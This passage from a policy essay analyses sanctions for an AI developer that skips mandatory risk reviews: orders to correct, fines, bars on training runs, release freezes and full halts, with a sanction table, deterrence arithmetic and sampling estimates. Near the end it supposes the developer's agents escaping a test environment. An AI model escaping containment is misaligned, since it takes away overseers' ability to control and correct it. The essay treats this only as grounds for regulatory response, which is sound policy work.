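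Officials could also misuse the power to halt training or release. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally applies to companies linked to hostile states, according to The New Republic's *Who's Deciding Where the Bombs Drop in Iran?*. The dispute had nothing to do with deficient safety management, but a government willing to act this way could also order a safety audit of a company it disliked.

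The June export order raised a similar concern. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. A vague standard for management would be worse, because any large company has an overdue review somewhere that a hostile official could use as a pretext.

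Legislators could reduce this danger by limiting the grounds for a halt to failings that a court can check, such as missing reviews and ignored orders. They could also separate the auditors from the official who orders the halt, and let the company appeal quickly to an independent board, as a grounded airline can. These measures would not fully protect a company from a government willing to ignore the board.

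The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes a bill that would require companies to build a shutdown mechanism into their AI systems. Its objection is weaker against a halt for deficient management, because an authority can order managers to stop a training run without a built-in switch.

### An audit finds skipped reviews

In a hypothetical case, the law requires developers to carry out a risk review before they start a large training run, give a model in training new access to outside systems, use a model internally for the first time, or release it. An independent audit finds that one developer skipped the review for 12 of the 40 such steps it took over a year, including nine in the weeks before a launch. None of the developer's models has caused harm, and its next large training run is due to start in three months.

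| Sanction | Trigger | What it stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to correct | The audit finding | Only unreviewed work that is still running and could reach outside systems | The authority checks the 12 late reviews and the reviews of new steps |
| Fine | Managers knew the rule and skipped the reviews anyway | Nothing | Payment |
| Bar on the next large training run | The developer misses the deadline, or skips further reviews | Any run above a set size | Completed reviews, a safety case for the run, and a clean sample of recent steps |
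| Freeze on release | A model awaiting release has no complete review | That model, or all new models if the gap is widespread | A complete review, with outsiders repeating some of the tests |
| Full halt | The developer loses control of a model and cannot contain it, falsifies records, or defies a bar | Training, new releases and internal use with tools | A staged restart after outside checks |

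The audit finding by itself justifies the order to correct. The developer would have 30 days to complete the missing reviews, starting with models and tools still in use. It would also have to explain why it skipped them and give one named executive the power to postpone a launch. If one of the 12 steps gave a model internet access, the developer would have to cut that access until it finished the review, which might take a few days.

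The link with launches suggests that managers skipped the reviews knowingly, so a fine would also be appropriate. Suppose the earlier launches brought in an extra $100 million of profit, and the authority had a 50% chance of detecting the skipped reviews. The deterrence condition would then require a fine above $200 million. California's SB 53 would cap the fines for 12 violations at $12 million. Even a large enough fine would not show whether the developer's next training run was safe, so it should accompany the order rather than replace it.

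Suppose the deadline passes, the developer has finished 7 of the 12 reviews, and it has skipped the review for another new tool. It has now failed to correct a known fault, which is much better evidence of bad management than the original audit. The authority should bar the large run. Because the run has not started, the developer loses less than it would from an interruption, and it can use the computers for smaller work in the meantime.

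Before lifting the bar, the authority has to be confident that the developer has changed its habits. If the developer still skipped 30% of its reviews, as it used to, there would be only about a 3% chance that 10 steps chosen at random would all have been reviewed. Ten reviewed steps are therefore good evidence that it no longer skips reviews that often. But a developer that skipped 10% of its reviews would still pass this check 35% of the time. To reduce that chance to below 5%, the authority would need to see 29 reviewed steps in a row, which would take almost nine months at last year's rate.

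A full halt, like the closure of a chemical plant, would leave the authority no normal work to inspect, which is a strong reason to choose the bar first. The authority could accept 10 clean steps, let the large run begin, and require the developer to stop for another inspection after using a tenth of the planned computing. The NRC similarly let Peach Bottom restart at reduced power.

The authority can freeze a release before it bars the developer from large training runs. If one of the missing reviews concerns a model due for release next week, the authority should hold back that model immediately, because the public would bear the risk of any mistake. The developer could still fix security faults in its existing products, and could replace an older model if outside testers confirmed that the new one was safer. If the developer completed the review and the testers reproduced its results,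 the release could go ahead even if large training runs were still barred.

Nothing so far justifies a full halt. The skipped reviews are serious, but the authority can deal with them by limiting the work they affect. That would change if, while the bar was in force, some of the developer's agents escaped from a test environment and staff spent three hours arguing about whether to stop them. The authority would then have evidence of a real hazard and of managers who could not respond to it. The milder measures would also have failed, so all five premises would be plausible.

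The halt should still allow some work, such as isolated research into the cause of the escape and monitoring of existing products. An independent board should hear an appeal within days, and the authority should have to justify the halt again every month. To restart, the developer would have to let outside testers try to break its containment. The authority would also run unannounced drills, and staff would have to stop the affected work within 30 minutes each time. Safety work would restart first, then small training runs.

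The developer might pass these tests within a few weeks while its managers are still skipping risk reviews. The authority should then lift the halt but keep the bar on large training runs.
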